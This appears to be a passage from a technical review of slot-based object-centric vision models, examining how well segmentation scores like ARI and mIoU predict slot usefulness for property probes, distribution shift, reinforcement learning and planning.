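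The result still deserves some weight because it held on four datasets with different objects and properties. An uninformative score would be unlikely to be repeatedly higher for the designs with more useful slots. ARI seems to be a sensible way to rule out designs that cannot separate the objects in a given dataset. We would need to test models that are more alike to find out whether it helps beyond that.

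### Changing one thing within a design

The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021), which compares variants of MONet, GENESIS and IODINE. Each model was trained with and without the penalty it normally uses to encourage a simple, orderly latent vector, as in a VAE. The paper also compares the usual MONet, which rebuilds the image with masks from a separate network, to a version that uses masks decoded from the slots.

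To measure how readable the slots were, Dang-Nhu trained a predictor f to recover the true property values v from the slots z, and calculated the normalised error

$$I = \frac{\lVert f(z) - v \rVert_2}{\lVert v \rVert_2}$$

where lower is better. The table gives the averages of three runs on Multi-dSprites, with both scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Penalty | ARI | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
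| MONet, separate masks | Yes | 95 | 45 |
| MONet, separate masks | No | 98 | 36 |
| MONet, decoded masks | Yes | 80 | 26 |
| MONet, decoded masks | No | 91 | 32 |
| GENESIS | Yes | 85 | 24 |
| GENESIS | No | 96 | 30 |
| IODINE | Yes | 80 | 37 |
| IODINE | No | 75 | 61 |

Removing the penalty from GENESIS raised its ARI from 85 to 96 but raised its prediction error from 24 to 30. Both changes were large compared with the variation between runs. Both measures also rose for MONet with decoded masks, though its error varied more. In standard MONet and in IODINE, the version with the higher ARI had the lower error. So two of the four pairs support the idea that object properties are easier to predict from the slots of models with better masks, and two contradict it.

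The rank correlation between ARI and prediction accuracy across all eight rows is about 0.17. Excluding the version of IODINE without the penalty, which is worst on both measures, changes it to about -0.25. With so few models, neither number means much on its own, but the change of sign shows how much one weak model can affect the result.

With the penalty in place, switching MONet to decoded masks lowered its ARI from 95 to 80 but also cut the prediction error from 45 to 26. Dang-Nhu explains that when the model has to use the decoded masks to rebuild the image, the slots have to store them accurately. Papa and colleagues gave much the same reason for Slot Attention's advantage over MONet. In their study, the design that decodes masks from its slots had better masks as well as better slots. Since decoding improved MONet's slots even though its masks got worse, the slots probably improved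 because they had to store each object's outline, not because segmentation improved.

On CLEVR, all six variants of MONet and GENESIS had an ARI between 90 and 93, but their prediction errors ranged from 47 to 65. The lowest and highest errors both came from GENESIS, which had an ARI of 91 and an error of 47 with the penalty, and an ARI of 92 and an error of 65 without it. Their ARI scores therefore gave no reason to prefer the version with the lower error.

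Dang-Nhu also measured more directly whether each slot represented a single object, using a score based on which slots the predictor relies on for each object. A slot that matters for only one object scores 1, and one that matters equally for two out of five objects scores $1 - \log_5 2$, or about 0.57. Among the trained models on Multi-dSprites, this score was negatively correlated with ARI. For GENESIS, removing the penalty improved the masks but lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.64.

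Information about objects can become more mixed while their masks become cleaner, because in both MONet and GENESIS, the network that produces a slot receives the whole image along with the mask. A correct mask indicates which object to encode, but the network can still include information about the others.

These experiments are small and don't show that ARI is useless. Dang-Nhu reports that all the scores start low and improve together during training, so ARI does distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. It is less reliable for ranking models that already separate objects fairly well.

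### Newer models and harder scenes

Jiang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Slot Diffusion*, report both segmentation and property prediction for more recent models. Their model, Latent Slot Diffusion (LSD), uses a diffusion decoder, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, guided by the slots. They compare it with SLATE and SLATE+, a version that uses a stronger, pretrained network to compress the images.

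The table gives results as percentages on plain CLEVR, ClevrTex (whose objects and backgrounds have one of 60 materials), and MOVi-E (which has up to 23 complex objects per scene).

| Dataset | Model | FG-ARI | mIoU | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | SLATE | 69.2 | 64.0 | Shape 95.7, material 97.6 |
| CLEVR | SLATE+ | 88.6 | 66.6 | Shape 95.7, material 98.0 |
| CLEVR | LSD | 76.3 | 37.5 | Shape 75.2, material 94.2 |
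| ClevrTex | SLATE | 44.2 | 49.5 | Shape 74.2, material 69.7 |
| ClevrTex | SLATE+ | 70.7 | 53.0 | Shape 71.6, material 63.6 |
| ClevrTex | LSD | 64.4 | 62.5 | Shape 80.2, material 75.6 |
| MOVi-E | SLATE | 46.1 | 28.6 | Category 38.9 |
| MOVi-E | SLATE+ | 45.3 | 20.6 | Category 38.0 |
| MOVi-E | LSD | 52.2 | 37.6 | Category 43.0 |

In these results, FG-ARI is a poor guide to how well representations predict object properties. On ClevrTex, SLATE+ has an FG-ARI 26 points higher than SLATE's but is six points worse at predicting material. It is also worse on shape, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. On CLEVR, SLATE+ beats SLATE by 19 points of FG-ARI, but its accuracy is barely higher. LSD also has a higher FG-ARI than SLATE on CLEVR, but is 20 points worse at predicting shape.

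The stricter mIoU tracks property prediction more closely. On these three datasets and a fourth, MOVi-C, the model with the highest mIoU was also the best or tied for best on every property tested. Dittadi and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their study, ARI was reliable, while the covering scores, which are also based on IoU, were inconsistent.

The harder scenes may be part of the reason. When the background is textured, a slot that takes in some of it also takes in detail that could be confused with the object's. Jiang and colleagues blame a similar mixing of object and background for LSD's weak results on CLEVR, even though CLEVR's background is plain. So the claim that background errors are harmless may be true of Slot Attention but not of every model.

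They also tried to repair those errors. LSD's powerful decoder could apparently memorise CLEVR's plain background without using the slots, so they added ClevrTex images to its training data to make memorising harder. Its mIoU on CLEVR rose from 37.5 to 59.8, while FG-ARI stayed at 76.3. But shape accuracy rose only from 75.2 to 80.5 per cent, and position error increased from 0.86 to 0.99. SLATE predicted shape with 95.7 per cent accuracy, although its mIoU was just four points higher than the retrained model's, so poor masks can explain only a small part of LSD's disadvantage.

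On MOVi-E, SLATE+ cut the images into blocks of roughly equal size instead of finding objects. Its mIoU was eight points below SLATE's, but SLATE had hardly any advantage with the probe. SLATE+'s accuracy on category was only one point lower, and its error in position was 2.15 against SLATE's 2.09. One possible reason is that many objects in a crowded scene are small, so a block may often contain most of one object and little else.

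### Some properties depend on masks more than others

Jiang and colleagues also replaced LSD's simple convolutional encoder with a U-Net, which combines fine detail with information from the whole image. They kept the rest of the model. On ClevrTex, mIoU rose from 53.8 to 65.0. Shape accuracy rose from 75.0 to 81.6 and position error fell from 1.50 to 1.10, but material accuracy fell from 84.4 to 77.8. On MOVi-C and MOVi-E, where material was not tested, the masks and all the predictions improved.

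As with IODINE's decoder, the better masks may not have caused the better predictions. Jiang and colleagues found that the simple encoder mainly produced low-level features such as colour and position. These features are bad for finding whole objects but could be quite good for recognising a surface.

There is also reason to expect that splitting an object harms predictions of its shape and position more than predictions of its colour or material. Half a brick-patterned cube still shows the bricks, but the cube's shape is harder to make out, and the centre of the fragment is not the centre of the cube.

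ARI does not distinguish splitting from merging, though merging is likely to damage every prediction. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) shows this with a square divided into 16 equal segments, where a model that merges neighbouring segments can have the same ARI as one that splits them. The paper proposes two scores, one that falls when segments are merged and one that falls when they are split.

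This may help to explain SLATE's results on ClevrTex, where Jiang and colleagues observed that SLATE and SLATE+ often split objects. If splitting is the main reason for SLATE's low FG-ARI of 44.2, its slots could still be quite informative about material, and they were. Correlating the two separate scores with each property would test this explanation better than another correlation with ARI alone.

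### When the masks are part of the property test

Any comparison of the newer results with the older ones has to account for how each study paired slots with objects. Dittadi and colleagues based their main results on loss matching, whereas Jiang and colleagues used mask matching. *GLASS* (2024), which tests a later diffusion-based slot model, also uses mask overlap to assign labels to slots.

This choice can have a large effect. On the textured scenes of Papa and colleagues, MONet's property scores were significantly higher with loss matching than with mask matching, especially for numerical properties, whereas Slot Attention's scores depended less on the method. Bad pairings caused by poor masks may also explain part of mIoU's success in the results of Jiang and colleagues. Repeating their probes with loss matching would show how much of mIoU's advantage remains.

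Other research separates the masks from the representation. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) describes a method that learns object representations by mixing parts of the representations of different images, without using Slot Attention. The method performed about as well as specialised object-centric methods on object-level tests, including property prediction. To get masks for the segmentation test, the researchers froze the representation and trained a new decoder on it to rebuild the images.

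Such a model's masks are read from its frozen vectors after the representation is finished, just as colour and shape are, so they cannot have made the representation more useful. If segmentation and property prediction were also strongly correlated across models of this kind, the likely cause would be how well the vectors keep information about different objects separate. A researcher who wanted better property predictions would then do better to improve that separation than to improve the masks.

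## What happens to the link under distribution shift

The correlations between mask quality and property prediction come from models tested on the same kind of images as their training data. After a distribution shift, such as an object appearing in a colour never seen in training, slot models often still separate the objects, but a probe often predicts the changed objects' properties much less accurately. A high segmentation score is therefore weaker evidence of useful slots on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

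### How the images change

Dittadi and colleagues trained slot models and VAEs on the original datasets, then tested them on altered images. Three of the alterations affect one object, and three affect the whole scene.

| Change | What happens to the image | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| New colour | One object's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue change at random | All except Multi-dSprites |
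| New texture | One object takes on the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa* | All |
| New shape | A triangle joins the ellipses, squares and hearts | Multi-dSprites |
| Occlusion | A grey square covers 16 per cent of the image | All |
| Cropping | The central part of the image expands to fill the frame, so objects look 1.5 times as large | All |
| More objects | Scenes have more than the six objects seen in training | CLEVR |

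The researchers ran two tests on altered images, which they never used to train the encoders. In the first, they used a probe trained on the original images to predict properties in the altered ones. In the second, they trained a new probe on the altered images and left the encoder unchanged. If the old probe fails and the new one succeeds, the slots still hold the information but in a different form.

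A probe can't predict a colour or shape that isn't among its categories, so the researchers left out colour and material when they had changed an object's colour or texture, and shape when they had added a triangle. For a recoloured cube in CLEVR, the results cover its shape, size and position, which had not changed.

### One altered object

A new colour or shape usually had little effect on ARI, although Slot Attention on Tetrominoes was an exception. A new texture lowered ARI moderately in some cases. Reconstruction error often rose significantly even when ARI fell only slightly, so the models could apparently still find the altered object but not reconstruct it accurately.

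The probes predicted the properties of the unaltered objects about as well as before. This is a hoped-for benefit of separate slots, since altering one object should not affect how the others are represented. Predictions for the altered object were often significantly worse.

ARI can't establish that the altered object had a good mask and a bad slot, because it covers all the foreground objects in an image, while the property scores cover only the altered one. Suppose a scene has six objects of equal size, and the model segments five of them perfectly. If it splits the altered object evenly over two slots, ARI falls only to about 0.95. If it leaves the altered object in the background's slot, ARI stays at 1, because the foreground version doesn't count that error. Dittadi and colleagues report mask scores for whole scenes, so the altered object's mask may have degraded more than their results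 suggest.

### Retraining the probe

Training a new probe on the altered images did not significantly improve performance. The same was true for probes of other sizes and for mask matching. Dittadi and colleagues take this to suggest that the shift damages the representation itself, not just the probe's ability to read it.

The researchers' training procedure weakens this conclusion. They trained the new probe only on the unaltered objects in the same images, to keep inaccurate slots from biasing it. But the slots of those objects had hardly changed, so the new probe learned from much the same data as the old one and was unlikely to do better.

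For example, the encoder might store the size of every recoloured object in a consistent but unfamiliar way. Only a probe trained on recoloured objects could learn this code. The experiment can't distinguish this case from one in which the slot has lost the object's size.

### Changes to the whole scene

Changes to the whole scene are a better test because the new probe trained on all the objects. Cropping often lowered ARI significantly, while occlusion and adding objects to CLEVR scenes affected it only marginally. Property prediction generally got worse, by about as much as it had for a single altered object. New probes did slightly better than the old ones but did not match performance on the original images.

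The shortfall that remained after retraining is fairly good evidence that the slots had become less informative. Some of it may have been unavoidable, because when the grey square hides part of an object, no encoder can recover that part with certainty.

The old probe's results after cropping are harder to interpret. Cropping moves objects away from the centre of the image. The published procedure also rescales the image and masks, but does not mention the position labels. If the labels stayed the same, the old probe would get positions wrong even from perfect slots, while a new probe could learn the new scale.

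Slot Attention is a more concrete example of a model scoring well despite a problem. When CLEVR scenes had more objects than in training, its ARI did not fall significantly. Yet sample reconstructions suggest that it could not always handle the extra objects, even with additional slots. SPACE handled them remarkably well. Even the VAEs usually reconstructed the right number of objects, though they got some sizes, colours or shapes wrong.

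These experiments don't measure the link between segmentation and usefulness under shift. Dittadi and colleagues plot the changes in ARI and in property prediction separately, but do not correlate the two changes or repeat their rank correlations on the altered images. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on the original images, and their ARI scores rank them in the same order. If occlusion lowers the accuracies to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 but doesn't change ARI, the rank correlation is still 1. The model with the highest ARI would still be the best one, but nobody could tell from the ARI scores that all three had become much less useful.

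### Transfer to new datasets

In *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) tested a much larger shift, in which many things change at once. They applied models trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, to six other datasets with almost 19,000 images in total. Some contain photographs and others rendered scenes, and most include object categories absent from COCO. They used a seventh dataset, PASCAL VOC, only for analysis because COCO includes all its categories.

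*Zero-Shot Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, scored only the masks and left the contents of the slots to future work. The 2025 version adds linear probes for each object's position and, where labels exist, its category.

On average, DINOSAUR trained on COCO and transferred to the target datasets was 1 per cent better on category and 11 per cent worse on position, in relative terms, than DINOSAUR trained on each target dataset. The results varied widely between datasets. In each cell below, the first number is for the model trained on the target dataset and the second is for the model trained on COCO.

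| Dataset | FG-ARI | mBO | Category accuracy (%) | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOVi-C | 63.1 → 67.0 | 33.3 → 34.5 | 70.7 → 77.1 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| MOVi-E | 74.0 → 71.1 | 25.5 → 24.2 | 64.3 → 70.4 | 0.44 → 0.45 |
| YCB | 67.5 → 60.2 | 28.9 → 42.2 | no labels | 0.54 → 0.77 |
| ClevrTex | 91.3 → 82.5 | 40.1 → 35.2 | 90.7 → 83.4 | 0.90 → 0.76 |
| EntitySeg | 43.0 → 43.5 | 19.6 → 19.4 | 25.9 → 24.1 | 0.53 → 0.54 |

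On ClevrTex, both the masks and the predictions got worse. On YCB, which contains household objects, FG-ARI fell by seven points while position prediction improved a lot. On MOVi-E, FG-ARI fell by three points while category accuracy rose by six. Changes in mBO matched changes in position prediction more closely than changes in FG-ARI did. Both rose on YCB, fell on ClevrTex, and changed little on the other datasets. This is only suggestive, because there are just five datasets and the mask and probe scores come from separate experiments.

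Comparing different models on the same new dataset gives a different result. The next table compares four models trained on COCO, including SlotDiffusion, which has a diffusion decoder, and SPOT, which builds on DINOSAUR with an improved decoder.

| Dataset | Model | FG-ARI | mBO | Category accuracy (%) | Position (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClevrTex | FT-DINOSAUR | 86.0 | 50.1 | 79.9 | 0.70 |
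| ClevrTex | DINOSAUR | 82.5 | 35.2 | 83.4 | 0.76 |
| ClevrTex | SlotDiffusion | 77.0 | 45.0 | 77.8 | 0.67 |
| ClevrTex | SPOT | 63.3 | 40.0 | 70.7 | 0.55 |
| EntitySeg | FT-DINOSAUR | 48.1 | 28.4 | 19.4 | 0.51 |
| EntitySeg | SlotDiffusion | 43.7 | 25.1 | 21.5 | 0.36 |
| EntitySeg | DINOSAUR | 43.5 | 19.4 | 24.1 | 0.54 |
| EntitySeg | SPOT | 41.7 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 0.42 |

FG-ARI has a rank correlation of 0.8 with each of the two probe scores on both ClevrTex and MOVi-C. On EntitySeg, a set of varied photographs, the correlation is 0 for position and -1 for category. Four models are too few to show much, but these results give no reason to expect models with high FG-ARI on new photographs to have more informative slots. mBO is no better a predictor here, since DINOSAUR has the lowest mBO on both datasets and the best position predictions.

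### Better masks from fine-tuning

FT-DINOSAUR is the most useful case, because Didolkar and colleagues designed it to improve DINOSAUR's masks. On unseen data, average FG-ARI rose from 68.4 to 71.2 and average mBO from 32.7 to 42.9. Yet its category accuracy was lower than DINOSAUR's on all four datasets with category labels. Position prediction improved on two of the six datasets and got worse on the other four, though by only 0.01 on one of them.

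Its last training stage, which used larger images and a more efficient decoder, raised mBO by 5 to 12 points on every new dataset without changing the probe results much. Category accuracy changed by about two points at most, and the largest change in position R² was an increase from 0.45 to 0.51 on EntitySeg.

An experiment on COCO, with no distribution shift, suggests why fine-tuning may have hurt. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) compared each slot with the average of DINOv2's patch vectors inside that slot's mask. For FT-DINOSAUR, a probe identified the object's category 49 per cent of the time from the slot and 61 per cent of the time from the average. For DINOSAURv2, both figures were about 63 per cent. Both tests used the same masks, so the masks can't explain FT-DINOSAUR's 12-point gap. Some of the category information in the patch vectors was either missing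 from FT-DINOSAUR's slots or harder for the probe to read there.

Didolkar and colleagues also found that DINOSAUR models trained on photographs find objects in rendered scenes quite well, while models trained on rendered scenes do poorly on photographs. They scored only masks in that experiment, so the slots' contents may or may not follow the same pattern. They leave other downstream tasks on unseen datasets to future work. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) has since tested planning with objects of unfamiliar colours, sizes and shapes, but it reports mask scores only for familiar images.

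### True masks and unfamiliar combinations

Another way to test the role of segmentation is to supply the true masks, because any remaining failure must then have a different cause. In *EditCLEVR*, Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish (2026) rendered pairs of simple scenes that differ in one property of one object, such as a red cube that turns blue. They averaged a pretrained network's features inside each object's true mask and used a linear probe to predict every object's properties in both images. By one of their measures, the probe passes if it predicts the new value of the changed property and none of its other predictions change.

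With DINO features, the probe passed the test on 86 per cent of pairs when the combinations of colour and shape were familiar, but on only 31 per cent when cubes and cylinders swapped colour ranges. With DINOSAUR's own slots, the figure fell from 69 to 14 per cent, even though the test left out pairs in which no mask overlapped the changed object well.

The predictions clearly got worse under this shift despite good masks. But the vectors may have been fine, because the shift also affected the probe. If its training data included blue cubes but no blue cylinders, the probe could have learned to treat blue as evidence against a cylinder. Training a new probe on the swapped colours would help to show whether the original probe caused the errors.

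The same experiment also provides some of the more direct evidence that masks matter. Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish kept the DINO features and changed only the source of the masks. With masks from SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation model, the pass rate was 56 per cent on familiar combinations and 24 per cent on unfamiliar ones. With DINOSAUR's masks, it was 21 and 4 per cent. The true masks gave the highest pass rate and DINOSAUR's the lowest, with and without the shift. However, DINOSAUR's slots did far better than the DINO features averaged inside the same masks, so how a model turns a region into a vector also made a large difference.

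## Segmentation quality and reinforcement learning

Segmentation scores have so far poorly predicted which slots work best in reinforcement learning. In the main comparison of slot models for this purpose, the model with the lowest FG-ARI produced the best agents overall, and changing the network that reads the slots could turn success into failure with the same masks. But the slot models in that comparison all segmented about equally well. In a later study of planning, which included much worse masks, success rose with segmentation quality until the masks were good.

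### How an agent uses slots

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an image, chooses an action, and sometimes receives a reward. Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, train a slot model on a million images of random scenes. They then freeze the encoder, which turns each image the agent sees into a set of slots, and a pooling layer combines the slots into a single vector. A policy network uses this vector to give each possible action a probability, and a value network uses it to estimate how much reward is still to come.

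The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes an action more likely if that action led to more reward than the value function predicted, and it limits how much the policy can change in one update. Only the pooling layer, the policy and the value function learn from the reward.

Yoon and colleagues mostly use a transformer as the pooling layer. It can relate every slot to every other slot, and the order of the slots doesn't affect its output. The simpler alternative is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which takes the slots joined end to end.

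An agent is a harder test of slots than a probe. A probe is trained on the right answer for every object, while an agent has to learn from occasional rewards which objects matter and what to do about them. The agent may therefore fail even if the slots contain everything it needs.

### Which tasks benefit from slots

Yoon and colleagues built four tasks out of flat coloured shapes. The agent is a red circle that can move in four directions.

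- In the goal task, it has to reach a blue square without touching any other object.
- In the pushing task, it has to push the blue square into a marked area. It can't push two objects at once, so it has to plan a route around the others.
- In object comparison, it has to reach the one object that has no duplicate in the scene.
- In property comparison, it has to reach the one object whose colour or shape is unique.

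The study compared twelve representations, including the simulator's true list of objects and their properties. Each agent trained for 2 million steps, and the success rates below are averages over three random seeds. The table leaves out two single-vector representations that did no better than chance on the comparison tasks.

| Representation | Object comparison | Property comparison | Goal | Pushing |
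|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.973 | 0.968 | 0.974 | 0.795 |
| SLATE | 0.979 | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.787 |
| Slot Attention | 0.975 | 0.947 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| Slot Attention, larger | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.986 | 0.047 |
| IODINE | 0.698 | 0.624 | 0.916 | 0.003 |
| Several CNNs, trained with the agent | 0.537 | 0.567 | 0.974 | 0.490 |
| One CNN, trained with the agent | 0.225 | 0.232 | 0.987 | 0.784 |
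| Grid of CNN features, trained with the agent | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.976 | 0.291 |
| Grid of pretrained patch vectors | 0.216 | 0.219 | 0.901 | 0.049 |
| VAE | 0.386 | 0.387 | 0.674 | 0.340 |

Slots helped most where the agent had to compare objects. These scenes contain four objects, so picking one at random succeeds a quarter of the time. The single CNN and both grids did no better, while SLATE and the two versions of Slot Attention did about as well as the true state. The grids also used a transformer pooling layer, so dividing the scene into many vectors isn't enough. These results fit Yoon and colleagues' argument that the vectors need to correspond to objects.

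The goal task hardly needs slots, at least with few objects. With six objects, the CNN's success rate fell to 0.746, while SLATE's was still 0.95. The VAE's performance dropped with fewer objects. It matched SLATE on both the goal and pushing tasks with one object, but with three its success rates were only 0.686 and 0.345, against 0.992 and 0.787 for SLATE.

Slot Attention matched SLATE on three tasks but never succeeded at pushing, even though the pushing scenes contain the same kind of simple shapes.

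### FG-ARI ranks the agents in the wrong order

Yoon and colleagues also scored the four slot models' masks and probed their slots on images from each task. These are the results for pushing:

| Model | FG-ARI | Position (R²) | Colour accuracy | Shape accuracy | Agent's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.936 | 0.741 | 0.880 | 0.968 | 0.000 |
| IODINE | 0.926 | 0.858 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
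| Slot Attention, larger | 0.919 | 0.899 | 0.988 | 0.977 | 0.047 |
| SLATE | 0.919 | 0.875 | 0.991 | 0.997 | 0.787 |

FG-ARI was negatively correlated with success on all four tasks. The rank correlations, calculated from the published averages, are -0.6 for the goal task, -0.95 for pushing, -0.4 for object comparison and -0.8 for property comparison. Reconstruction error was no better at predicting success on the pushing task, where SLATE's error was about twice Slot Attention's.

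Small differences in FG-ARI didn't help in choosing among these models, which all segmented well, but the experiment doesn't show that better masks make agents worse. It compared only four models, two of which are different sizes of the same design. Their FG-ARI scores across all the tasks lie between 0.910 and 0.936, so their order may partly reflect chance. The range is narrow because the researchers used simple 2D shapes that existing slot models could segment, so that poor slots would have little effect on the agents. That was sensible for comparing slots with other representations, but it means that the experiment can't show what happens to an agent when segmentation gets much better or worse.

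SLATE and IODINE make a more informative comparison. On the pushing images, a probe could predict the objects' position, colour and shape about equally well from either model's slots, yet the agent using one model's slots succeeded 79 per cent of the time and the agent using the other's almost never did. Neither the masks nor a lack of this basic information seems to explain the difference.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that these scores matter mainly when one of them is much worse than the rest. In the goal task, for example, colour accuracy was 0.658 for IODINE and at least 0.799 for the others, and IODINE's agent was the least successful. The agent has to find a blue square, which is hard if it can't reliably recognise blue. Slot Attention's position score was only 0.512 on the same task, but this didn't visibly hurt its agent's performance, because the agent only has to get near the target.

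### The same slots with different pooling layers

Replacing the transformer with an MLP cut SLATE's success rate from 0.787 to 0.03 on pushing and from 0.979 to 0.238 on object comparison, which is about chance. On the goal task it fell only from 0.985 to 0.9. The slots, and therefore the masks, were the same with the transformer and the MLP.

This is probably because slots have no fixed order. An MLP has separate weights for each position in its input, so what it learns about a blue square in the second slot doesn't carry over when the square appears in the fifth. A transformer applies the same weights to every slot.

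The researchers also tried two other pooling layers that ignore the order of the slots. Deep Sets processes each slot separately and combines the results, and a Relation Network does the same with pairs of slots. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Task and representation | Transformer | Deep Sets | Relation Network | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing, true state | 0.027 | 0.697 | 0.317 | 0.795 |
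| Pushing, SLATE | 0.787 | 0.103 | 0.093 | 0.030 |
| Pushing, larger Slot Attention | 0.047 | 0.273 | 0.087 | – |
| Property comparison, true state | 0.968 | 0.880 | 0.870 | – |
| Property comparison, SLATE | 0.980 | 0.513 | 0.150 | 0.229 |
| Property comparison, larger Slot Attention | 0.970 | 0.650 | 0.410 | – |

A transformer given the true state did as badly at pushing as one given Slot Attention's slots. The true state describes every object correctly, so Slot Attention's failure needn't mean its masks or slots were bad. The transformer may be hard to train when rewards are this rare. An MLP given the true state did well, presumably because the simulator can list the objects in the same order every time.

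Yoon and colleagues suggest that SLATE succeeded with the transformer pooling layer because its slots, learned with a transformer decoder, suit that kind of layer. In support of this, SLATE beat the larger Slot Attention at pushing when both used a transformer, and lost to it on both tasks when both used Deep Sets. The explanation is plausible, but SLATE also reconstructs a compressed code for the image, while Slot Attention reconstructs the pixels, so the decoder may not be the cause.

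These results show that the ranking of slot models for reinforcement learning depends on the pooling layer. For pushing, SLATE looks far better than Slot Attention with a transformer but worse with Deep Sets. A model's segmentation score is the same with either pooling layer, so it can't predict both rankings.

### New colours, shapes and numbers of objects

The agents were also tested on scenes that differed from those in training. Adding objects had little effect on most of the slot models. In property comparison, SLATE's success rate fell from 0.927 with the usual four objects to 0.913 with six. Giving the distractors new colours in the goal and pushing tasks also had little effect, and the CNN was about as robust to this change as SLATE.

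New colours and shapes hurt performance much more in the comparison tasks, where every object matters. The table shows results for property comparison when both colours or both shapes are new to the agent.

| Representation | FG-ARI on familiar scenes | Familiar scenes | New colours | New shapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 0.930 | 0.920 | 0.357 | 0.627 |
| IODINE | 0.922 | 0.640 | 0.320 | 0.533 |
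| Slot Attention, larger | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.443 | 0.620 |
| SLATE | 0.911 | 0.927 | 0.590 | 0.527 |
| True state | – | 0.943 | 0.293 | 0.153 |

The rank correlation between FG-ARI and success is -0.8 for new colours and +0.8 for new shapes. Neither number is reliable with only four models, but choosing a model by FG-ARI would have worked well for new shapes and badly for new colours.

The slots' advantage over the true state is less impressive than it looks, because the true state encodes each colour and shape as an arbitrary number. A new colour is therefore a number the agent did not encounter in training, whereas a slot may at least represent it similarly to a familiar colour.

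In another test, the agent trained and acted among objects that were absent from SLATE's training data. SLATE segmented these objects accurately but reconstructed them imperfectly, and the agent still succeeded 96 per cent of the time on object comparison and 90 per cent on property comparison. Separating the objects seems to have mattered more here than reproducing their appearance, although the paper reports no mask scores for this test.

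### Imperfect masks on a robotic task

In a fifth task, a simulated robot finger has to touch a blue cube before it touches any other cube. SLATE segmented these scenes less well, sometimes splitting objects between slots and not capturing the finger accurately. Even so, the agent that used SLATE learned faster and ended with a higher success rate than agents that used a CNN or a VAE.

Slots therefore didn't need good masks to beat these two alternatives. This test doesn't show whether better masks would have helped further, because SLATE was the only slot model in it. That would require comparing many versions of a slot model with a wide range of mask scores, all with the same pooling layer and training settings. Yoon and colleagues instead tuned the transformer's depth and some of the PPO settings for each task and model.

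### An earlier study with many more representations

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) ran a study on that scale, but with VAEs. They trained 240 VAEs on images of a robot finger and a cube, then used them to train 11,520 policies to reach or push the cube. They tested the policies with new cube colours and with a sphere in place of the cube, and tested a subset on a real robot.

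The researchers scored each VAE's disentanglement rather than masks. Disentanglement is the degree to which each entry of the VAE's vector represents a single property, and, like segmentation quality, it was expected to make a representation more useful. In the reaching task, some measures of disentanglement correlated weakly with success on cube colours that the encoder had seen but the policy had not.

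A probe also tends to predict the scene's properties more accurately from more disentangled VAEs, which could explain the correlation between disentanglement and success. Träuble and colleagues therefore estimated each VAE's expected success from its probe accuracy and subtracted this from its actual success. The remainder no longer correlated with disentanglement. The same adjustment would be worth making for segmentation scores, but Yoon and colleagues' four slot models are far too few to make it.

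Probe accuracy was a useful predictor of reward, as long as the probe faced the same kind of shift as the agent. Accuracy on familiar images correlated with reward when the colours were new to the policy but not to the encoder. When the colours were new to both, accuracy on familiar images was unreliable, but accuracy on images with a similar shift predicted reward. Training the probe also takes about a thousandth of the computation needed to train a policy to reach the cube.

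### Planning with better and worse slots

Nazirjonov and colleagues varied slot quality directly, though they studied planning and not reinforcement learning. Their agent has a world model, a network that predicts how the slots will change after each action. To reach a goal shown in an image, the planner tries out 300 sequences of actions in the world model, keeps the 30 best, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. The best sequences are those with the lowest cost

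$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \hat{z}_k - z_{k,\text{goal}} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}_k$ is the predicted content of slot k and $z_{k,\text{goal}}$ is its content in the goal image.

The researchers trained a separate world model on each of a set of copies of SlotContrast, a slot model for video, taken from different stages of its training. They kept the planner and the design of the world model the same. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, planning success had a Pearson correlation of 0.96 with FG-ARI and 0.94 with mBO. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Success levelled off once the masks were good.

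This is better evidence for segmentation scores than anything in Yoon and colleagues' study, because the masks ranged from poor to good. However, Dang-Nhu found that masks and slot contents tend to improve together during training, so SlotContrast's later copies probably had more informative slots as well as better masks. The study also used video versions of the scores, which are lower when an object moves from one slot to another between frames. Some of the benefit may have come from this consistency, which the cost above depends on.

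Planning may also be more sensitive to bad slots than reinforcement learning is. The planner's objective depends on every slot, so an error in any of them can make a bad plan score well. A PPO agent gets its reward from the environment and can learn to ignore a slot that doesn't help.

In a second environment, where a robot arm moves a cube, success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation scores, which depend mostly on the large, easily segmented arm and little on the small cube that matters for the task. Success also had less room to improve, since random actions already succeeded 48 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent in PushT.

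Even in PushT, other parts of the system could make up for bad masks. VideoSAUR, another slot model for video, broke objects into fragments and mixed them with the background. Planning with its slots succeeded 74.7 per cent of the time, against 84.7 per cent with SlotContrast. VideoSAUR's success rate rose to 85.3 per cent when the researchers gave its world model direct readings of the agent's own state and trained it to predict some slots from the others. The same additions barely changed SlotContrast's results or made them worse.

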